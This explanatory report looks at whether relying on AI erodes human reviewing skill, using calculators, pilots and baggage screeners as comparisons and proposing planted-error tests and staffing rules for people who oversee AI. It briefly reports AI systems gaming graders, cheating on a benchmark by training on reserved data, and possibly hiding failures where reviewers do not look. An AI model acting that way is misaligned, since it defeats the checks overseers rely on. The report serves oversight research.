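The calculator trials tell us more about how to keep a skill while using a tool than about how much harm AI will do. Pupils who kept doing arithmetic by hand lost little, and the AI studies also suggest that continued practice matters. But a calculator does one narrow job and is almost never wrong, while an AI system can make plausible mistakes in almost any part of a task. Employers also have less reason than schools to keep people practising.

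### The cases side by side

| Case | Skilled before the tool came? | How reliable was the tool? | What researchers tested | Time with the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators in ordinary lessons | Partly, from hand arithmetic | Almost never wrong | Production | Mostly weeks or months | No clear loss in mixed classes, slight loss in Grade 4 |
| Rigged calculator | Yes, to varying degrees | Wrong on purpose | Checking | One session | Most students accepted answers 15% too high |
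| Open chatbot, Turkish school | No | Right about half the time | Production | Four sessions | Exam marks 17% lower |
| Guided chatbot, same school | No | Supplied with the right answers | Production | Four sessions | Little or no difference |
| AI assistant for a new code library | Skilled programmers, new to the library | Could write both programs correctly | Finding faults, reading code, concepts | About an hour | Lower scores, especially on finding faults |
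| AI discussions of news items | No special training | Raised accuracy while in use | Checking | One month | Unaided accuracy fell, but no comparison group |
| AI suggestions in customer support | Mixed | Not measured | Production (speed only) | Months | Staff stayed faster during outages |
| Polish endoscopists | Yes | Raised detection on average in trials | Production (finding growths) | Three months | Detection fell, but other things changed too |
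| Experienced Norwegian endoscopists | Yes | No measurable benefit to them | Production (finding growths) | One phase of a trial | No clear lasting change |
| Airline pilots | Yes | Rarely fails | Steering, navigating, noticing a failed instrument | Years | Steering mostly intact, the rest weaker |

*The main cases in which researchers tested people who had used a tool.*

People tended to learn least where the tool took over the part of the task they needed to practise, which the open chatbot and the coding assistant could do. Calculator pupils and support staff still did some of the work unaided. The Polish doctors don't fit this pattern well, because their detection rate fell even though they also kept doing some work without the software, but the fall may have had other causes.

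A tool's accuracy is a poorer guide to whether it harms learning. Calculators were nearly always right and did little harm in the average class, but people learned less with a chatbot that was wrong half the time and also with an assistant that could write correct code.

There is least evidence about the overseer's own job, which is judging finished work. Only the rigged calculator, the news items and part of the programmers' quiz involved this, and none of those studies lasted more than a month. The pilots and doctors had years of experience, but researchers mostly tested how well they did the task themselves. No study in the table measured how many of a machine's faults experienced people catch after they have stopped doing the work and only review it, although many programmers are now moving into that position.

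### Why some people find the calculator reassuring

Scientific American's opinion article *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator* recalls a mid-1970s survey in which 72% of respondents, mainly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh-graders. One professor asked, "What do they do when the battery runs out?" The article argues that calculators went on to broaden school mathematics and that AI will do something similar for other subjects. As evidence, it claims that high-school students now use and understand graphing calculators better than engineering undergraduates did a generation ago. That gain is in working with the calculator, so it doesn't answer the professor's question about what pupils do without one.

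Margondai and colleagues count the calculator meta-analyses as evidence against harm, along with a 2025 review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. But they call it an open question whether generative AI will follow the same pattern.

Both bodies of evidence are less reassuring than they look. Most of the gains from calculators disappear under stricter standards of evidence. In the studies of older adults, people with better cognitive health may have found it easier to take up new technology. Margondai and colleagues also cite research on satellite navigation in which habitual users had worse spatial memory and declined faster over three years. This is closer to the loss of a particular skill, so the record of earlier tools is mixed.

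People who expected calculators to ruin ordinary arithmetic were largely wrong about the pupils in the trials. That gives us reason to doubt that AI will destroy skill wherever people use it, but much less reason to expect no harm where people stop practising, because the trials hardly tested that.

### Where calculators and AI differ

In *LLMs are not calculators*, Daniel Jackson (2025), a computer scientist at MIT, grants that the fears about calculators may have been overblown, but calls it "dangerously misguided" to take comfort from that. Most people who cannot multiply 23 by 17 get by well. But chatbots can also write and summarise, and Jackson worries about a future in which most people cannot express themselves in full sentences. If people work out what they think by writing it down, they might also lose some of their ability to think things through.

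Jackson also points out that estimation was always separate from calculation, and that calculators never took it over. The shop assistant with a calculator still has to do the rounding to check the answer. An AI system can supply the estimate, the working and a review of the working, so its user may practise none of them. Margondai and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI also composes the thought. They present this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

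The two tools also go wrong in different ways. When a calculator shows a wrong answer, the user has almost always pressed the wrong key or chosen the wrong sum. Jackson gives an example of how a chatbot can fail. He asked GPT 5.1 whether adding a number to a phone book and then removing it always leaves the phone book as it was. It doesn't if the number was already there, because adding it changes nothing and removing it deletes the original entry. On one run the model missed this case. On another it found the case, but only after incorrectly listing conditions as enough to rule the problem out. A calculator gives the same answer every time the same sum is entered.

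People who estimate can often tell when a calculator's answer is wrong, but poor work by an AI system can look good. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six AI models with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in chance of success. Reviewers who judged by presentation would therefore have overrated the AI proposals.

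The mistakes AI makes also change quickly, whereas someone who learned in 1975 which mistakes to expect with a pocket calculator would still be right today. In December 2025 Jackson described chatbots as poor at exact reasoning and very good at loose, open-ended tasks. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) reports a test from ten months later, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of 50 unpublished physics problems. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the next version solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted, a weakness he thought AI had overcome. That is one commentator's impression, but a reviewer who had learned to distrust the exact reasoning and trust the rest would have been checking for the wrong mistakes.

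Better models do not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. If a model got 98% of the physics answers right, a reviewer would be looking for one mistake in fifty. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialities would need much longer. Few people could find the mistake by redoing the work, and after dozens of correct answers they would have good reason to stop looking.

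Schools also kept hand arithmetic on the timetable after calculators arrived, but employers pay for finished work, and practice without AI reduces this month's output. Even teachers can find it hard to keep people practising without AI when it is available. Jackson warned the students in his software course against Cursor, a coding tool that automatically selects which parts of a program to read and change. Almost 80% of them seem to have used it anyway, and it broke the framework their projects relied on, apparently without their noticing.

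Some of the differences favour AI. It can ask a pupil what she has tried so far, as the guided chatbot did, or criticise a solution she worked out herself, and a calculator can do neither. An AI system that often makes mistakes also gives its reviewers practice at finding faults, just as Bainbridge noted that plant operators stay in practice where alarms are frequent. This benefit should shrink as models improve.

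### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues state the pessimistic view most strongly, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than a person can study them, so the person starts approving them quickly. People who approve quickly spend less time looking for evidence, considering other explanations and doing the task themselves, so they become less able to catch the next mistake.

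Mitchell and colleagues think training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. A tired reviewer tends to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce agents that write more such plans. The next reviewer would then find even less to question. An agent that could predict which parts its reviewer would not inspect might also hide its failures there.

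Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, which the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. Calculators are like search engines in this respect, since they do nothing until somebody presses a key. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents are changing faster than research on how people cope with them.

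*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Much of the research it cites shows that current oversight works badly, but not that it destroys overseers' skill. For example, developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan may still be able to spot a fault if they look, in which case the problem would be automation bias or fatigue. The research on people learning new tasks concerns never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, so it may not apply to the many overseers who learned their trade years ago.

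Some of the evidence is also weak in itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and found less connectivity among those who used a chatbot. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most", because it had only 54 participants and critics have since documented problems with its analysis. Even if the result is sound, it may mean only that people's brains are less busy while a chatbot does the writing, not that they have become worse at writing or checking.

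*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) followed AI use over time by surveying students and staff at a German institute three times in six months. In the last survey, 48% solved the hardest of four mathematics problems, but the share who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher. This fits the view that people struggle to verify AI's answers. But each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, not all of them the same people each time, and there was no comparison group without AI, so the study cannot show that using AI made anyone worse at checking.

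There is reasonable evidence that people often oversee AI badly, but much less that overseeing it weakens an ability they once had. The remedy depends on the cause, since tired reviewers need shorter sessions and fewer requests, while reviewers who have lost a skill need practice. To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign programmers either to only review an agent's code for a year or to review some and write some themselves. If those who only reviewed were worse at finding faults at the end, even when rested and told that the code contained some, lack of practice would be the likely cause.

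### If AI checks AI

All this would matter less if AI systems could do the checking themselves. For some work, a machine can already settle whether an answer is right. Jackson explains this with a standard idea from computer science, that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. For example, the formula "P and (not P or Q)" is true when P and Q are both true. To find such values, a person may have to try every combination of true and false, which means four combinations with two variables but more than a billion with 30. Checking a proposed answer takes one pass through the formula.

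People can also check a formal proof without redoing the reasoning. If an AI system writes a long one, a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it. Automated tests do something similar for code, though they cover only the cases that somebody thought to test.

People still have to make sure the machine is checking the right thing. Margondai and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. If a translation is wrong, the result may be a valid proof of the wrong statement, which is the same kind of error as the cable-drum mistake. AI systems can now do more of the translating, but then somebody has to check it. Jackson adds that omissions are hard to check for, because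 the reader has to know what is missing.

No tool can check a choice of research the way a proof checker checks a proof. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. An AI model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher out of five.

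The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. All the other models scored close to what a coin toss would, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best on general tests of AI agents. So a model can be good at doing work without being good at this kind of judgement.

The models made mistakes that would worry anyone who wanted to use them as reviewers. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. When the researchers removed the question, the models did 17 points better on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

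However, *TASTE* is weaker evidence of a human advantage than the figures of 60% and 77% suggest. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. The researchers' 77% applies only to pairs with a clear favourite, and they agreed only 53% of the time before they had talked and before the weaker preferences were set aside. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the model could not search the web. Above all, nobody carried out the research to see which proposals were worth pursuing, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

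Models do much better when an experiment can show who is right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems on which every solution received a score. The models and experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, making it about 2.3 times as efficient (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The advantage may therefore be small, but the model cost about a thirtieth as much. Anthropic similarly reports that AI agents looking for ways to make a model less deceptive found a method that outscored experienced researchers' ideas.

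These results do not contradict *TASTE*. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Baig and colleagues tested, and running a series of experiments is a different task from choosing between two plans. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, so a model could try something, see the score and try again. A reviewer deciding whether a project is worth a year's work gets no score until much later, if ever.

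Much ordinary work lies in between. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Two of the models lead the group's own index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee, a shortfall that benchmark scores alone would not have revealed.

A good score can be misleading if the model broke the rules to get it, so Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for cheating. People then checked every case it flagged. About a third of the invalid submissions involved training on data the rules reserved for checking progress. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the latest models. The human check caught the auditor's false alarms but could not reveal cheating the auditor had missed.

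The main difficulty with leaving the checking to AI is that the checker may share misconceptions with the system it checks. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes and a second system catches nine in ten of them, so ten faulty results get through. If 30 of the mistakes come from a misconception the two systems share, the second system misses all 30. It catches 63 of the other 70, and 37 faulty results get through. The numbers are invented, but a shared misconception is plausible, especially if both systems come from the same developer. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A system trained to satisfy a checker could learn to exploit the kinds of mistake the checker misses.

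A team that sees 63 flagged faults cannot tell from that number whether the checker missed seven or 37. To find out, someone who can recognise faults has to examine a sample of the work the checker passed. AI checkers can therefore greatly reduce how much work people review, but the remaining reviewers may need more skill, because the checker will already have caught the easy faults.

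## Testing, practice and staffing for a team that reviews AI work

An organisation can test whether its reviewers still catch mistakes by planting known errors in the work they review and counting how many they find. It can use the results to estimate how much unaided skill, and how many people, it needs in case its automated checks fail. Nuclear plants and airlines already have to keep their operators in practice, and airports test baggage screeners with planted threats. Gan and Gan have proposed a way to combine practice and testing for people who check AI, but they illustrate it with a simulation and have not tried it on a real team.

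### Rules that require recent practice

Federal regulations require American reactor operators to stay in practice. Under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, an operator at a power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, an average of less than five hours a week. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision before returning to duty.

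A routine shift gives little practice at emergencies, so the regulations also require rehearsals. Operators practise some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as a failed instrument or a malfunction in an automatic control system. They can do much of this on a simulator. They must also pass a practical test every year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts two years at most. Counting shifts alone would miss some losses of skill, such as those of the accountants who were at work the whole time but forgot routine tasks while an automated system did them.

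The rule for American airline pilots is simpler. According to eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and those made in a good enough simulator count. A pilot who has lapsed must make three more, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, supervised by a check pilot who must then certify that the pilot is proficient. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand, so a pilot can satisfy it and still leave most of every flight to the autopilot.

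In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later it still had no way to determine how often they did, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

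Formal tests also revealed little about how well pilots flew by hand. The rules let pilots use some automation during their evaluations, and one examiner told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot "as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake.

The FAA has since added hand-flown arrivals and departures to simulator training and tests, under rules due to apply from 2019, and its *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines further guidance. But pilots still seem to get little practice on ordinary flights. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group, reports that hand flying at three large airlines averaged less than five minutes of total flight time.

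The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers but sets no comparable minimum for practice. According to Gan and Gan, Article 26 contains this requirement, while Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Neither article specifies how to check that overseers could manage while an automated component is not working. Mitchell and colleagues write that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret outputs and intervene, with little attention to whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

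Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three parts of the reactor rules. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular unaided tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision temporarily if they fell below the minimum. The organisation would base that minimum on the share of errors it needs people to catch, since hours of practice are only a means of catching them.

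### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airline pilots spend most of a flight monitoring, but FAA inspectors told auditors they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening to what pilots called out. Only five of 19 simulator training plans mentioned monitoring. The auditors noted that an examiner could measure whether pilots detect a change in the autopilot settings. Airports already test baggage screeners in much the same way.

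Screeners rarely see a real bomb, so an airport cannot judge them by how many they catch. Instead, airports test them with software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener flags a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, screeners who find too few of these images must have extra training and pass a test before they resume work.

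Planting threat images can also improve detection. People are more likely to miss something that rarely appears, and planted images make threats less rare. They also give screeners regular feedback that they would otherwise lack. Reviewers of a reliable AI system face the same two problems, because they see few mistakes and may never learn which ones they missed.

The best evidence on how well such tests work comes from one European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years, to find out how many images a screener must see before the score reflects ability more than luck. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people.

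About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the screeners were finding fewer than 90% of them. That is enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9, which required an average of 214 and 481 images respectively. Screeners saw about 345 in six months. Over the four years they found a growing share of the images, so their scores bunched near the top and became harder to tell apart. In the last six months, no screener had seen enough images for a reliability of 0.9.

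Most people who review AI work would take much longer to build a reliable score. Suppose a programmer reviews 20 code changes a day and 3% of them contain a planted error, about the same share as at the airport. The programmer would need about 357 working days to reach 214 planted errors. An employer would therefore learn more by pooling a team's results than by ranking its members, unless it gave them test sessions with many more errors.

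A good score on planted images seems to reflect real ability. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

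Unrealistic images are one likely reason. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport, and the ratings suggested that 34% of the planted images there were unrealistic. A gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it, or a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. The problem was much more common with loose items in trays (65%) than with bags (8%). Screeners who notice such signs may start looking for bad editing instead of weapons.

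Planted errors in AI work could have the same weakness. If a manager types a mistake into code that an AI system wrote, a reviewer might notice the change in style and find the mistake without understanding it. Planted errors adapted from mistakes the system has made would probably work better. For teams that check AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest errors such as an unsuitable statistical test, a wrong sign, or test data that has leaked into the training data. These tests measure only how well people find the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. The employer also has to remove every planted error afterwards, or the test will create real faults.

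Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge people's performance. Reviewers who know their pay depends on catching planted errors may also concentrate on those and neglect other faults. A reliable score requires many errors, so one miss is a poor reason to discipline someone, though it may be a good reason to offer them a break.

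### Measuring skill with d′

The airport's records had another gap. They did not show how often screeners flagged harmless bags by mistake, so nobody could calculate d′, which combines the hit rate with the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags 80% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49. A reviewer who flags 95% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones has the same d′, and finds more faults only because they need less evidence to flag an item.

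In practice, d′ does not separate skill from suspicion perfectly. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional screeners to inspect bags normally and then to flag them more readily. Their d′ fell when they flagged more, although their ability had presumably not changed. This is possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, so flagging more bags adds many false alarms but fewer extra hits than the formula predicts.

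Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a related measure, which gives less weight to false alarms:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

They set s at 0.5 for X-ray screening. When s is 1, the formula gives d′. Nobody knows the right value for people reviewing code or diagnoses, but mistakes in that work also vary in difficulty. If a team's d′ falls after its manager tells everyone to be more careful, the team may not have lost any skill.

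### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Gan and Gan use d′ to put numbers on their argument that a good automated checker gives managers less reason to pay for human skill. They work with its square, because the squares add up if the sources of evidence are independent:

total d′² = what untrained people can detect + human skill + the automated checker

They set the first term, the baseline, at 0.25. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, untrained people would then find about 13% of errors.

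If training raised the human skill term in Gan and Gan's formula from 2 to 3, the formula implies that people with no checker would find 56% of errors instead of 44%, a gain of 12 percentage points. The same training would add about 7.5 points with the weakest checker in their simulation and about 0.1 points with the best one, because people and the best checker together already find more than 99% of errors.

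| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

*Results of Gan and Gan's simulation, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.*

The simulated managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error, yet a better checker still saves them money overall. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But it does much worse while the checker is down, especially at the start of the outage, before it has had time to retrain anyone.

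Many real organisations have even less reason to pay for practice, because their customers or patients bear some of the harm from mistakes. In the simulation, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears only 30% of the harm finds 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it bears all the harm.

A minimum standard could prevent the worst of this. Gan and Gan consider a rule that people must always be able to find at least half of all errors without the checker. For organisations that bear the full harm, the rule doesn't raise costs with the weakest or middle checker, because they already keep enough skill, but it raises them by about 15% with the best checker. The rule also gives some protection against an attacker who saves errors for the moment the checker fails. Requiring only an average over good and bad periods would give no such protection, because the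 attacker can choose the worst period.

The size of these effects depends on numbers that Gan and Gan chose, such as the checker being down 20% of the time and people losing 15% of their skill each period without training. The main conclusion also depends on people's skill being a substitute for the checker. But some tools may make expertise more valuable, for example by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret. A better tool would then give managers a reason to invest in skill.

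### How much skill to hold in reserve

If the checker fails, new training does not help at once. The team has to manage with the skill it already has, which may fade in the meantime. Gan and Gan therefore calculate how much it must have at the start:

skill needed at the start = skill needed to meet the target / (survival rate)^(lag − 1)

The survival rate is the share of skill that remains after each period. The lag is the number of periods before new training starts to help. The exponent is one less than the lag because the team still has its full starting skill in the first period.

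In an invented example, a team's reviewers work without their automated checker. They find 80 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flag 5 of 100 sound items. Their d′ is 2.49, and its square is 6.18. Subtracting the untrained baseline of 0.25 leaves a skill of 5.93.

The team aims to find at least 75% of errors without the checker, at the same false-alarm rate. That requires a d′ of 0.674 + 1.645, or 2.32. Its square is 5.38, which is 5.13 above the baseline, so the team meets its target today.

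Now suppose that the team loses 10% of its skill each quarter and that new training takes three quarters to have an effect. The team must start with a skill level of 5.13 / 0.9², or 6.33, but it has only 5.93.

| Quarter after the checker fails | Skill above the baseline | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.93 | 80% |
| Second | 5.34 | 76% |
| Third | 4.81 | 73% |

*The invented team's results if its checker stays down and nobody gains any new skill.*

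To stay above 75% throughout, the team would have to find about 82% of errors at the start. The margin it needs grows quickly if training takes longer. With a lag of eight quarters, the team would have to start with a skill of 10.7 and find about 95% of errors.

A failure could last nine months if the work changes and the checker no longer covers the new kind of error. A broken service usually comes back sooner, but this problem could take much longer to fix. The organisation should then test its reviewers on the new work, because a good score on familiar cases may not carry over. If the failure is short, the team only needs enough skill to last until it ends. People may also regain skill by checking everything themselves while the checker is down, which would lower the requirement.

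### What the test cannot show

The invented team falls short by 0.40, but a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items is far too small to establish that. With these results, d′ has a standard error of about 0.26. The 95% confidence interval for the team's skill above the baseline runs from about 3.7 to 8.7, so the team might already be failing its target or have more skill than it needs.

False alarms cause most of the uncertainty, because the result depends on only five of them. If the reviewers had wrongly flagged eight sound items instead, their measured skill would be 4.80 and they would miss the target on the first day. Using 400 sound items would reduce the standard error of d′ to about 0.18. To distinguish 5.93 from 6.33 with reasonable confidence, the organisation would need nearly forty times as many items of each kind as in the original test. An organisation with a small team would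 do better to aim well above the minimum than to measure the team's skill so precisely.

The survival rate is even harder to estimate. A loss of 10% in one quarter would lower the team's skill by about 0.6, which is less than half the standard error of a single test. Gan and Gan recommend leaving longer gaps between tests, using more cases or pooling results across people. The organisation also has to record how much practice and training people had between tests. Otherwise it may conclude that skill lasts well when people were practising.

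The same tests can show how well reviewers use the checker. Suppose the team's checker, tested alone, has a d′² of 9, enough to find 91% of errors with 5% false alarms. Adding the team's own 6.18 gives 15.18, so people and checker together should find about 99%. If together they find only 91%, the reviewers are adding nothing. They may be deferring to the checker, or they may be good at finding only the errors it also finds. Repeating the checker's own test on recent work can also reveal that it has become less accurate.

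### How many people the team needs

A team can have enough skill on average but too few people who are good enough. Suppose an organisation would have 150 hours of urgent review a week if its checker failed, and each person can do 30 hours. It would need five qualified reviewers. If 80% of the staff pass the unaided test at any given time, it would need at least 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 people, so seven on the roster.

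If a team needs five qualified reviewers and each member independently has an 80% chance of being qualified, a team of seven will have too few about 15% of the time. This falls to about 6% with eight members and about 2% with nine. Holidays and illness would increase the risk.

Thirty hours of careful review a week may also be too much. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on security, quotes an EU regulation under which cabin-baggage screeners should not normally review images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch, and must then do something else for at least ten minutes. At that rate, a person working 40 hours a week could review for fewer than 27 hours, and the organisation would need six qualified reviewers and a roster of eight. Reading code is different from scanning X-rays, so code reviewers might need a different schedule, but Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display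 also suggests that long sessions are a mistake.

A team that meets its 75% target still misses one error in four. If a second reviewer checked everything again and the two missed errors independently, together they would find about 94%, but they would also wrongly flag almost twice as many sound items. Review time would double to 300 hours, so the organisation would need ten qualified people and a roster of 13. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same difficult errors. Reserving second reviews for decisions that could do serious harm may be more sensible.

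An organisation should also count the people in each reviewing job separately. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 32%, so the average number of submissions per chair increased from 11.6 to 14.1. An AI company could likewise have plenty of people to read code but too few who can decide what to do when the readers disagree.

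### Ways to keep or replace the skill

**Practice without AI** is the most direct remedy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task themselves. If seven reviewers each did this for about four and a half hours a week, roughly the minimum for reactor operators, they would spend about 32 hours in total, or about one person's weekly reviewing time. Nobody knows whether that is the right amount for code or medicine. The kind of practice also matters, since the programmers who learned a library without AI probably learned to find faults by fixing their own.

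Exercises may replace some of the real work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues in which medical trainees learned certain skills better from simulations with deliberate practice than from traditional clinical training. But the aviation auditors cite a 2013 NASA study suggesting that the responses pilots practise in scripted training may not carry over to unexpected events in flight. To make drills less predictable, an organisation could switch off its checker on an ordinary day without telling reviewers the date in advance, provided somebody else checks the work before it goes out.

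Rotation lets reviewers practise while still producing useful work. They might spend some weeks working with AI and others doing the same job without it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this as a way to prevent both fatigue and over-reliance. It isn't guaranteed to work, since the Polish endoscopists worked both with and without AI and may still have become worse at finding growths. Reviewers can also practise during ordinary work by writing down their own judgement before they see the AI system's, which leaves a record of what they thought unaided.

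Hiring experienced people raises a team's skill quickly, but only if other organisations are still training them. Training juniors is slower and has to start before the checker fails. In the invented team, training already under way could close the gap if it added about 0.33 to the team's skill by the third quarter. Juniors will also need to do some tasks that AI could do faster, since they have no earlier skill to rely on.

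Reviewers also need an incentive to find faults. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving the job to anyone who benefits when the AI system's output is approved, and against judging reviewers by how much they get through. Even a skilled programmer has a reason to overlook faults in an agent's code if they have to approve it to meet their own deadline.

**Accepting more false alarms** needs no preparation and can help at once. By the third quarter, the invented team finds 73% of errors. If it let false alarms rise from 5% to 10%, it would find about 83% by Gan and Gan's formula, or about 79% with s at 0.6, a value in line with several studies of X-ray screening. Either figure would meet the target, but someone has to deal with the extra alarms. If the team reviews 1,000 items a week and 20 of them are faulty, it would wrongly flag 98 sound items instead of 49.

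This remedy works less well when the team has lost most of its skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, people using the best checker find 21.5% of errors when it first fails. By their formula, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% would increase this to 50.6%, so people would still miss almost half the errors.

If the work can wait, pausing it until the automated checker is running again avoids the need for reserve reviewers. A second automated checker may also be enough, provided that it does not fail at the same time as the first or miss the same errors. A software company that can safely postpone a release may need no reserve reviewers for it, but a hospital that reads emergency scans does need them because its patients cannot wait.
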